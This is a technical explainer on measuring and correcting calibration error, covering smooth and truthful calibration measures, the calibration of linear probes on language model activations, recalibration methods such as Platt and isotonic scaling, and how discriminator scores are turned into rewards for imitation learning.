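### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error (smCE) weights each difference y − p by a function of the prediction that cannot change faster than the prediction. Without that limit, smCE would equal the exact ECE. For the classifier that outputs 0.49 and 0.51, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so smCE is about 0.005.

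Błasiok and colleagues prove these relations between the measures:

- ½ × lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 × lower distance
- lower distance ≤ distance ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance)
- distance ≤ exact ECE
- upper distance ≤ binned ECE + bin width

They recommend adding the bin width to binned ECE when using it to show that a classifier is close to calibrated. With ten equal bins, a binned ECE of 0.03 guarantees only that the distance from calibration is at most 0.13, before accounting for sampling error. The guarantee from smCE can be much weaker. If smCE is 0.01, the lower distance is at most 0.02, but these inequalities allow a true distance as high as 4 × √0.02, or about 0.57.

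The measures can also rank errors differently. This table compares them on the 1,000-case example when either 25% or 34% of the cases predicted at 0.2 are positive.

| Measure | 25% positive | 34% positive |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.095 | 0.140 |
| Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| smCE | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Z | −3.5 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises, while smooth calibration error (smCE) falls. With 34% positives, the errors at 0.2 and 0.6 have opposite signs, and smCE's weights can't change quickly enough between those predictions to count both errors in full. Any claim that one model is better calibrated than another should therefore specify the measure.

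Sample size limits how small a calibration error any test can detect. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) shows that with n cases, no method can reliably distinguish perfect calibration from miscalibration if the lower distance to calibration is below order 1/√n. Detecting an error half as large therefore takes about four times as many cases. A test based on smooth calibration error (smCE) reaches this limit, while tests based on binned expected calibration error (ECE) need more data. Futami and Nitanda point out that smCE is accurate to order 1/√n on a held-out test set but can be further off on the training set.

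### Truthful measures

A calibration measure can reward a forecaster for hiding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) calls a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error on a random sample. ECE is far from truthful in this sense. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 cases are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly never uses the same number twice, so the unbinned ECE on the sample is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE of about 0.013.

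Smooth measures have a milder version of the same fault. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases measured ECE, smCE or distance to calibration, whatever the labels are.

The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is an alternative measure. To calculate it, choose a boundary between 0 and 1 and split the cases by whether their predicted probability p falls below or above it. Sum p − y on each side, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the two sums, add the squares and divide by the square of the number of cases. ATB is the average result over all boundaries.

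ATB is truthful because chance adds the same amount to its expected error whatever the forecaster predicts. If case t has true probability p_t, its random outcome adds p_t(1 − p_t) to the expected squared sum of whichever bin contains it, so the total doesn't depend on the predictions. The rest of the expected error is never negative, and it is zero for the true probabilities. The usual binned error with squared gaps divides each bin's squared sum by the bin's size. Chance then adds more error when the predictions fill more bins, which favours putting every case into one bin.

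For the 1,000 cases with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected ATB is 0.000241 for the true probabilities and 0.000250 for a constant 0.5. The true probabilities now score better, as they should, but the difference is tiny because both forecasters are calibrated. ATB stops rewarding vague predictions, but it doesn't measure how informative predictions are.

These results assume that the forecaster makes all predictions before seeing any outcomes, as in an ordinary classifier test. If outcomes arrive one by one, a forecaster can improve a poor calibration score by making forecasts they know are wrong. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a period of fair coin flips followed by outcomes that are certain. Suppose it rains on 54 of 100 days forecast at 50%, and many certainly dry days follow. If the forecaster predicts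 50% on eight of those dry days, the record becomes 54 rainy days in 108 and the ECE falls to zero.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for this setting can be exactly truthful if it separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. But they make the possible gain from lying very small by starting with smCE, subtracting an allowance for sampling error, setting negative results to zero and adding a small multiple of the squared loss. The ratio of a truthful forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

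### Estimating the error on held-out data

V-ECE, introduced by Berta and colleagues, addresses the upward bias of binned ECE. Calibration error is the amount by which the best correction of the scores would reduce a suitable loss, so V-ECE estimates that reduction on held-out data. It splits the test cases into five parts, fits a correction on four, and measures how much it reduces the loss on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results.

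To estimate ECE, the correction only has to indicate whether each prediction is too low or too high. V-ECE adds y − p for each held-out case whose prediction appears too low, and p − y for each one that appears too high. If every direction is right, the expected result is the exact ECE, and each wrong direction lowers it. In the 1,000-case example, getting the direction wrong for the cases at 0.2 would reduce the estimate from 0.095 to 0.045. If the predictions are already calibrated, any correction reflects only noise, and the expected improvement on held-out cases is zero. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, though it can be too high in a particular sample.

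Berta and colleagues tested estimators of expected calibration error (ECE) on the predictions of 176 real binary classifiers. Real data don't reveal the true ECE, so they fitted a separate model to the relation between predictions and outcomes, and drew new labels from that model's probabilities. They then knew the true ECE on the new labels, and its median was 0.012. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the true ECE in 69% to 98% of the samples, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

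V-ECE tended to underestimate calibration error. Its median estimate was 84% of the true value for ECE, but only 37% for the squared calibration error, which also requires the correction to have the right size. A binned ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate for binary ECE, and methods that reuse the test cases were better at ranking models by binary ECE. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, so the results mostly concern small errors.

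The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In the 1,000-case example, all of the 0.095 is overconfidence, because in each bin the model gives too high a probability to the class it predicts. This is true even though the predictions of 0.2 are too low and the others are too high.

### What a calibration error means for a decision

Forecasts with a large calibration error can still lead to the right decisions. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, while the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% still makes the right choice every day. But if the loss is 0.3 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 for getting wet, the right threshold is 30%. This person then takes an umbrella when the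 forecast is 0.4, although the true chance is only 0.2. On those days the average loss is 0.1 higher than if they had left it at home, which adds 0.05 to the average over all days.

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that miscalibration can cost anyone who takes the predictions at face value, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

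An ECE of 0.2 therefore means that the worst-case loss is between 0.04 and 0.4.

By contrast, forecasts can have a small distance to calibration and still cause a large loss. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The distance to calibration is only 0.0001, but someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Adding random noise to the forecasts helps because decisions then no longer depend on such tiny differences. If the distance is ε, suitable noise reduces the worst-case loss to order √ε. Hartline, Wu and Yang prove that no method that adjusts forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better order.

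ECE thus limits the loss, unlike the distance, but is harder to estimate. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over intervals of predictions. Bairaktari and colleagues object that its guarantee either covers only corrections that keep the predictions in the same order or weakens as the number of possible actions grows. They also prove that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on the exact predictions and shrink to zero on large samples from every calibrated classifier.

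Soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) is a calibration measure for users who round predictions before acting on them. It comes with a grid size, and the user rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest grid points, so that the rounded value equals the original prediction on average. With an SCDL of 0.02, the grid consists of multiples of 1/64, and a prediction of 0.70 becomes 45/64 with probability 0.8 and 44/64 with probability 0.2. The user's loss from miscalibration is then at most four times the SCDL, or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in estimating SCDL from T cases shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T.

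Binned ECE also has a practical meaning if the user rounds every prediction down to the edge of its bin before acting, because the loss is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded predictions. For T cases, using about T^(1/3) bins (ten for 1,000 cases) makes the rounding error and the sampling error similar in size.

### Subgroups and missing inputs

None of these measures shows whether a score is calibrated within subgroups. All except the true distance to calibration use only predictions and labels. They therefore give the same result for populations A and B, although the predictions for group 1 are too low by 0.6 in A and by 0.2 in B. The true distance also depends on the inputs, but it is smaller in A, where the error for group 1 is larger. Small subgroups also have little effect on an average. A subgroup that makes up 1% of cases and has predictions off by 50 percentage points adds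 at most 0.005 to the ECE.

A tester who knows which subgroups matter can measure calibration separately in each, but each subgroup needs enough labelled cases to keep gaps due to chance small.

A calibration test can't detect errors on kinds of input missing from the sample. If one input in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A larger sample helps with rare inputs, but not if the source excludes them, as when a hospital tests a model only on adults and then uses it on children.

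## How well trained classifiers and probes are calibrated, and how to correct them

Some networks trained with a proper loss are well calibrated, while others are badly overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues trace how the findings have changed. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that small neural networks were well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the much larger networks then used to classify images were not. Later image classifiers and large language models have often been well calibrated without correction.

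Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains much of this. Developers trained the image classifiers of 2017 on small datasets until the networks fitted the training labels perfectly, so their training loss no longer showed how well they would do on new images. Many language models train on each piece of text only once, so reducing their training loss is nearly the same as reducing their loss on new text, which also removes miscalibration.

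### Why fitting the training data causes overconfidence

If a network gives every training case a raw score with the right sign, doubling the scores changes no decisions but lowers the log loss on every case. With labels of 1 and −1, the loss on a case is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the raw score. The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by making the raw scores larger.

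The table shows the effect for a classifier that is right on all its training cases and on 90% of new cases. For simplicity, its raw scores differ only in sign.

| Size of the raw scores | Confidence in the predicted class | Log loss on training cases | Log loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The best raw score size for new cases is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Training pushes scores past this size because the training set contains no mistakes that would make large scores increase the loss. Squared loss on a sigmoid or tanh output has the same problem, since the output only approaches its target as the raw score grows without limit.

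Regularisation counteracts this by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss, so that the loss is lowest at finite raw scores. These scores can still be too large or too small, so developers often choose the strength of the penalty by checking the loss on held-out data. Stopping training early also keeps the scores smaller.

Classifiers with many input features are especially prone to the problem. A linear classifier computes its raw score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With d features, it can separate almost any set of up to d + 1 cases, even if the labels are random. Fitting a training set that small perfectly is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

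### Probes on medical questions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Probes often have more features than training cases. Researchers use them to interpret language models, for example to test whether a model's activations differ between true and false statements. An output of 0.9 from such a probe means a 90% chance that the statement is true only if the probe is calibrated. Even then, it doesn't mean that the language model is 90% sure, because the probe learns from the researchers' labels.

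In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested whether probes can detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They took 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They then asked four open-weight language models whether each answer was correct, and recorded the activations at the end of the question. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on 800 statements in textbook style. It had 2,304 to 4,096 features, depending on the language model, so it could have fit almost any labelling of those statements perfectly.

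The four models and four styles gave 16 conditions. The table shows the probe's average ECE in each style, both raw and after each of two standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

| Writing style | Raw probe | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
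| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw scores clearly can't be read as probabilities. Platt scaling may have worked better than the table suggests, because each test used only about 100 statements. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 if its scores were spread evenly over the ten bins. Mishra and colleagues point out that 15 of the 16 conditions stayed above 0.05 after Platt scaling, but the tests were too small to show that a probe is below that level. They suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small sample. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression did almost as well as Platt scaling on the textbook style with a sample of the same size.

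The probes ranked the statements moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.81. Some of this performance may come from the rewriting, which tended to make correct answers longer. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested on the original exam answers, where word count was almost useless, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.65. A probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.49 on new statements, so the real probes had learned something from the labels.

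The scale of the scores changed much more between styles than the ranking did. For Llama-3-8B, one of the four models, the threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial style. A threshold chosen on textbook questions would therefore have worked badly on the other styles.

### Probes with lower calibration error

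Other studies from 2026 report much smaller errors. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's activations to distinguish machine-written from human text. On four kinds of text, both types of probe had an ECE between 0.000 and 0.010. Their AUROC on the same texts was almost exactly 1, and when nearly every decision is right, scores close to 0 and 1 are well calibrated. The low ECE therefore doesn't show that the probes had avoided overconfidence.

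One of these probes combined 100 features from each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of 3,200, and was trained on 1,500 cases. Like the medical probes, it could therefore have fitted random labels. But the machine-written texts were also easy to separate in the test set, unlike the medical answers. Quaremba and colleagues also tested harder tasks, such as detecting text that a model had only restyled, where the AUROC was about 0.9. Extreme scores would have been wrong more often on those tasks, but the ECE figures cover only the easy texts.

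Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, before a language model began to answer, whether it would solve a maths problem (*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*). They translated 3,000 problems from English into nine other languages and sampled five answers to each version. The probes were trained to predict the share of correct answers. For the model Qwen3-4B, probes trained and tested in the same language had an average ECE of 0.031 across the nine languages. A probe trained on English had an ECE of 0.125 in those languages. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.758 to 0.729.

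These probes also had more features (2,560) than training cases (2,100), and the problems were not easy to separate. The training method probably contributed to their good calibration within a language. Paganelli and colleagues used squared loss with a penalty on large weights, and chose its strength by the Brier score on separate validation problems. A target of 0.6 also does not push the probe's output towards 1. Mishra and colleagues used yes-or-no labels and a fixed penalty.

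Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes before and after a model answered a question. On factual questions, ECE across five open-weight models averaged 0.161 before the answer and 0.104 after it. ECE was usually lowest in the middle layers and often rose again near the output. It also fell as the training set grew from 25 to 500 examples, but improved little after 300 to 400.

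Kale then trained a linear predictor on activations from before the answer to reproduce the scores of the probe applied after the answer. This reduced the ECE on factual questions from 0.161 to 0.133. The new predictor did better than an ordinary probe even with 25 examples, but the comparison favors it because its targets came from a probe trained on the full training set.

Nonlinear probes can also have a low ECE. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict whether a language model could answer a search query from memory. On validation data, these probes had an ECE of 0.034 to 0.052 and an accuracy of 90% to 97%. The researchers then had the language models answer from memory, instead of searching, for the 5% of queries with the highest probe confidence. A model with 32 billion parameters lost only 0.3 points on a question-answering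 benchmark, but two models with 1.7 billion parameters lost 4.8 and 9.0 points.

This result is consistent with the low ECE. If a small model can answer few queries correctly, a probe can be well calibrated by giving almost every query a low score, and even the top-scoring 5% may have a poor chance of a correct answer. A fixed probability threshold, such as answering from memory only when the score is above 0.9, would have avoided answering many of those queries from memory if the probe was calibrated at high scores.

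| Study | What the probe predicts | Test data | ECE without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | whether a medical answer is correct | same style as in training | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Mishra and colleagues | whether a medical answer is correct | three other styles | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Kale | whether a factual answer is correct | same datasets, after answering | 0.104 |
| Paganelli and colleagues | how often a maths answer is correct | same language | 0.031 |
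| Paganelli and colleagues | how often a maths answer is correct | trained on English, nine other languages | 0.125 |
| Liu and colleagues | whether a model can answer from memory | validation data | 0.034 to 0.052 |
| Quaremba and colleagues | whether a machine wrote a text | same kind of text | 0.000 to 0.010 |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of probe type, sample size or regularisation by comparing rows, and binned ECE also depends on the number of test cases. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they show that calibration gets worse when the test data differ from the training data, even if the scores still rank cases usefully.

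### Methods of recalibration

Recalibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and fits a function that turns its scores into better probabilities. Fitting this function requires labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on. According to scikit-learn's manual, a classifier does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a function fitted to the training cases would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. If there are too few cases to set some aside, one can split the data into several parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

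**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with the raw score z as its only input:

p = σ(az + b).

It chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases. The slope a makes the scores more or less extreme, and the constant b moves all the log-odds up or down. The formula is exactly right if the raw scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves with the same variance. If the two means are m₁ and m₀, the variance is s² and the classes are equally common, then

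a = (m₁ − m₀)/s² and b = −(m₁² − m₀²)/(2s²).

For example, class means of 3 and −1 with a shared variance of 8 give a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. A raw score of 5 then corresponds to a probability of σ(2) = 0.88, whereas applying the sigmoid directly to the raw score would give 0.993. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the equal-variance assumption can fail when one class is much rarer than the other.

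**Temperature scaling** fits a single number T:

p = σ(z/T), or softmax(z/T) for several classes.

Setting T above 1 reduces confidence. In the earlier example, where raw scores of size 8 were right 90% of the time, T = 3.6 brings the confidence down to 0.9. The method never changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes it also leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a classifier whose scores are all too high.

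**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the values p₁, p₂, … that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)², with pᵢ ≥ pⱼ whenever case i has a higher score than case j.

Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher share of positives. If the sorted labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth cases are in the wrong order, so they are merged and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit any increasing curve, but it can also overfit, as in this example, where two positives at the top are enough to produce a probability of 1. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 cases. Its flat steps create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

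**Beta calibration** takes a score s between 0 and 1 and fits three numbers:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c.

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of s. If they differ, the correction differs at the two ends of the scale. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01. The formula is exact if the scores in each class follow beta distributions, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. Keeping a and b positive preserves the ranking of the scores.

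No correction method is best for every classifier. *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (Lucena, 2018) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. One test used a model that predicted deaths in hospital, with about 12,000 cases for recalibration. The model was underconfident in places, and about 80% of patients with a score of 0.6 died. The spline lowered the log loss from 0.2525 to 0.2442, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.2535 and isotonic regression to 0.2592. In another test, a very overconfident model predicted whether people had high incomes. All the methods helped, and Platt scaling reduced the log loss from 0.745 to 0.429 and isotonic regression to 0.398. It is therefore worth checking a correction on cases that weren't used to fit it before using it.

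### Recalibrating a tanh output

For a tanh output t, one should first recover the raw score, artanh(t) = ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), and then apply Platt scaling to it:

p = σ(a·artanh(t) + b).

With a = 2 and b = 0, this equals (1 + t)/2, the usual reading of a tanh output as a probability. If b is close to zero, a fitted slope below 2 means this reading was overconfident, and a slope above 2 means it was underconfident.

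Fitting σ(at + b) directly to the tanh output t works badly at the extremes. If (1 + t)/2 is calibrated, outputs of 0.99 and 0.9999 mean odds of 199 to 1 and 19,999 to 1. Because these outputs differ by less than 0.01, separating them correctly would take a slope of about 465, which would make almost every other probability far too extreme. Applying artanh first turns the outputs into scores of 2.65 and 4.95, which a slope of 2 separates correctly.

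Lucena found that a similar transformation helped with overconfident scores between 0 and 1. In the income test, fitting the spline to rescaled log-odds instead of the raw scores lowered the log loss from 0.403 to 0.393. Isotonic regression doesn't need this step, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Artanh can't recover a raw score once the tanh output has rounded to exactly 1, because artanh(1) is infinite. Clipping these saturated outputs to slightly below 1 gives a finite score, which is 3.8 if the limit is 0.999 and 8.7 if it is the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. The choice of limit can change the fitted slope considerably, which also changes the probabilities of cases that were never saturated.

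A safer approach is to treat the saturated cases as a separate group. If 300 held-out cases have an output of exactly 1 and 270 of them are positive, each gets a probability of 0.9. This is calibrated for the group, but it gives the same probability to cases with raw scores of 10 and 40, which may have very different shares of positives. To distinguish them, one has to rerun the network and save the raw scores.

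### What recalibration cannot correct

Recalibration adjusts scores but adds no information about the input. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. In one case from Mishra and colleagues, a probe scored a wrong answer to a statistics question at 1.000 and the correct answer at 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which is less overconfident, but the wrong answer still ranks higher.

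Calibrated scores barely help tell cases apart if the classifier or probe ranks those cases poorly. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to another collection of medical exam questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Half of the answers were correct, so most calibrated scores would have been close to 0.5.

Recalibrating each class separately can change which class has the highest probability. In Lucena's test on small photos with ten classes, this raised accuracy slightly, from 87.64% to 87.88%, and improved log loss much more, from 0.436 to 0.363.

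A correction can also fail when the population changes. If only the base rate changes, adjusting the odds is enough, but the relation between score and outcome often changes too. Paganelli and colleagues tried to correct their English-trained probe for Qwen3-4B with a single Platt correction fitted to problems in all ten languages. The ECE in the nine other languages fell only from 0.125 to 0.099. Training a new probe on a mixture of the languages, with the same total number of problems, reduced it to 0.043 and raised the AUROC from 0.729 to 0.741.

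A single correction gives every case with the same score the same probability. Suppose a score of 0.6 means an 80% chance of success in French and a 40% chance in Swahili, and both languages are equally common. The best correction leaves the score at 0.6, which is calibrated for the mixture but wrong by 20 percentage points in each language. A separate correction for each language would fix the average error at each score, but fitting these corrections requires labelled cases in every language.

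The same limit applies to any subgroup, such as the 100 patients in the earlier example whose medical history put their risk far above their calibrated score of 0.2. Correcting their scores requires the medical history as well as the score.

Recalibration can still improve decisions that compare scores from different classifiers. Paganelli and colleagues used their probes to choose which of eight language model configurations should answer each problem. When cost was ignored, the English-trained probes led to correct answers 80.8% of the time. Platt scaling didn't change the order of problems for any one model, but it made scores more comparable across models, which raised accuracy to 85.0%. The probes trained on all ten languages reached 86.6%, compared with 85.9% for always using the strongest model.

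### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier can give its most extreme scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a linear classifier for fever is trained on body temperatures between 36 and 40 °C and computes z = 2 × (temperature − 38). At 40 °C, z is 4 and the sigmoid gives 0.98. If a broken thermometer reports 60 °C, z is 44 and the sigmoid gives a score that rounds to 1. The score is this high because z keeps rising linearly outside the training range, where no data support such confidence.

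Many neural networks also give scores near the limits of their range for inputs far from the training data. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, which replace negative inputs with 0 and pass on positive ones unchanged, is linear in pieces, and there are finitely many pieces. A straight line leading away from the training data therefore eventually stays on a single piece. From then on, unless the raw score is constant, it rises or falls at a steady rate, and the sigmoid or tanh output approaches one of its limits. Some networks rescale their activations to a standard size, which can cap the raw score, but the cap may still be far above what the data justify.

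This may also explain why the medical probes' thresholds moved so much between writing styles. A linear probe's raw score is w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w is the weight vector. If a change of style adds the same vector δ to every statement's activations, every raw score changes by w·δ. The ranking within the new style stays the same, but the bounded scores may end up all near 0 or all near 1. Training on textbook statements does little to keep w·δ small, because those statements don't vary in style.

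Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. With T = 3.6, the raw score of 44 becomes 12, and the sigmoid still gives 0.999995. Held-out cases from the original population include no such inputs, so detecting the error requires labelled cases of the new kind or a separate check of how far an input is from the training data. The risk is greater when a probe's score is used as a reward, because training then favours any inputs that raise the score, including unfamiliar ones.

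## How a score is turned into a reward

A formula converts a discriminator's score into the reward the agent receives at each step. Most of the common formulas rise with the score, so they rank individual steps in the same order. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, which also depends on the formula's range, sign and steepness, so two developers who use the same discriminator with different formulas can train agents that behave differently.

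### Formulas for a sigmoid discriminator

Training a policy to imitate an expert with a discriminator's score as the reward is called adversarial imitation learning. Let D be the discriminator's sigmoid output, read as the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy. These are the usual rewards:

| Reward | Range | Value at D = 0.5 | Slope with respect to D |
|---|---|---|---|
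| D | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ln D | −∞ to 0 | −0.69 | 1/D |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0 to ∞ | 0.69 | 1/(1 − D) |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −∞ to ∞ | 0 | 1/(D(1 − D)) |

The value at D = 0.5 is the reward a policy receives per step once it matches the expert. The score has to be most accurate where the slope is steepest. If the reward is D, an error of 0.01 in the score is always an error of 0.01 in the reward. If the reward is ln D, mistaking 0.001 for 0.01 changes the reward as much as mistaking 0.1 for 1. The reward −ln(1 − D) is similarly sensitive to small errors near 1, and the fourth formula is sensitive to them near both 0 and 1.

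*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* uses −ln(1 − D) as the reward for simulated humanoids. In terms of the raw score z, this reward is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to 0 for very negative scores and close to z for high ones. The sigmoid keeps D between 0 and 1, but the reward has no upper limit.

The fourth formula equals z, so it undoes the sigmoid. If z is an accurate logit from balanced training, the reward is the logarithm of the density ratio between expert and policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, use it for legged robots because its sum then has an exact meaning:

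expected return = −KL / (1 − γ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log density ratio of policy to expert over the states the policy visits. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so raising the return moves the policy's distribution towards the expert's. If training used unequal shares of expert and policy data, z would be off by the same constant at every step.

This reward stops being useful when the discriminator separates the two sources too easily. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can happen when human motions copied onto a robot's body include sliding feet or feet that sink into the ground, because the discriminator can learn to detect those errors instead of the style of movement. They therefore trained a second policy to follow the human motions in simulation and used its movements as the expert examples. The discriminator's logits for the two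 sources then converged in simulation, and a real robot kept the desired style while climbing obstacles and recovering from disturbances.

In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) used ln D − ln(1 − D) as the only reward to train a robot policy with 7 billion parameters to put objects on a plate in simulation. Their discriminator compared the positions of eight joints with those recorded from a better policy, the teacher. The share of attempts that succeeded at some point rose from 26.2% to 76.6%, compared with 93.8% for the teacher. The discriminator received no information about the objects, so the reward measured resemblance to the teacher rather than success.

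An accurate discriminator was not enough to make the policy succeed reliably. In an early version with a different reward and different inputs, the discriminator was about 99.8% accurate, but the policy succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts. Versions with discriminators that were 70% to 80% accurate did no better. Success rose to 68.8% in a run with a higher learning rate for the policy, although the runs were not matched closely enough to isolate the cause.

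Zhu and Wang also smoothed the labels to 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the policy. The best D then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and the reward between −2.2 and 2.2. A step that the teacher and the policy are equally likely to produce still has a reward of 0. But a step with a true probability of 0.9 of coming from the teacher has a D of 0.82 and a reward of 1.5, whereas its log density ratio is 2.2.

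### Rewards from a skill classifier

In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without any outside task. A program draws a skill label at random, the policy acts on it, and a classifier q tries to infer the label from the states the agent reaches. The reward is

ln q(skill | state) − ln p(skill),

where p(skill) is the probability of drawing that label. With 128 equally likely skills, a guess at chance level (1/128) earns 0 and a certain, correct identification earns ln 128, or 4.85. A q of 0.001 for the correct skill earns −2.1.

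If q were the true probability, the average reward would be the mutual information between skill and state, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. An imperfect classifier gives a lower average reward. The base rate is less of a problem here than for other classifiers, because the developer chooses p(skill) and so knows it exactly.

### The motion-prior reward

Peng and colleagues convert the output D of their discriminator for animated characters into a reward with

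r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

With their targets of 1 and −1, the best output is D = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the movement came from the motion clips. Substituting this gives

D − 1 = −2(1 − p)

r = 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p).

When the character's movements match the clips, p is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. A reward of 0.75 therefore means a 50% chance that the movement is real, not a 75% chance. The formula p = 1 − √(1 − r) converts a reward back to a probability, so a reward of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.68. The slope of p(2 − p) is 2(1 − p), so the same small increase in p raises the reward more for a poor movement than for a good one.

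These formulas hold only near the optimum. The discriminator's last layer is linear, so its output can go above 1 or below −1. The reward is 0 for outputs below −1, but it also falls as outputs rise above 1, so an output of 2 gives a reward of 0.75, the same as an output of 0. The probability also refers to an unusual mixture of data, because Peng and colleagues train the discriminator on stored movements from earlier policies as well as movements from the current one.

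The formula remains common in robotics. Zhang and colleagues use it unchanged for humanoid robots that dodge, choosing one of four discriminators according to the direction the robot should dodge. A natural dodge to the right could therefore receive a low reward while the discriminator for the left is active.

*ADP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) applies the formula to momentum and contact forces instead of poses. Its reference data come from an optimiser that plans movements for a simplified physical model, so a high reward means the robot moves like the optimiser's solutions, not like a person. In simulation, the push strength that the robot survived 80% of the time was 16.7% higher than with the original motion-prior method, and it recovered in 47.9% less time. Since both methods use the same policy-training algorithm, the gain probably comes from the choice of features and reference data.

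Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on less than two seconds of a German shepherd walking and trotting. They weighted the motion-prior (style) reward at 0.6 and the task reward at 0.4. With these weights, a policy that matches the dog's movements earns a style reward of 0.45 per step, and a perfect style score would raise it to 0.6. They report higher style rewards with their training algorithm than with the usual one. But each run trains its own discriminator, so a higher reward could also mean that the discriminator was weaker.

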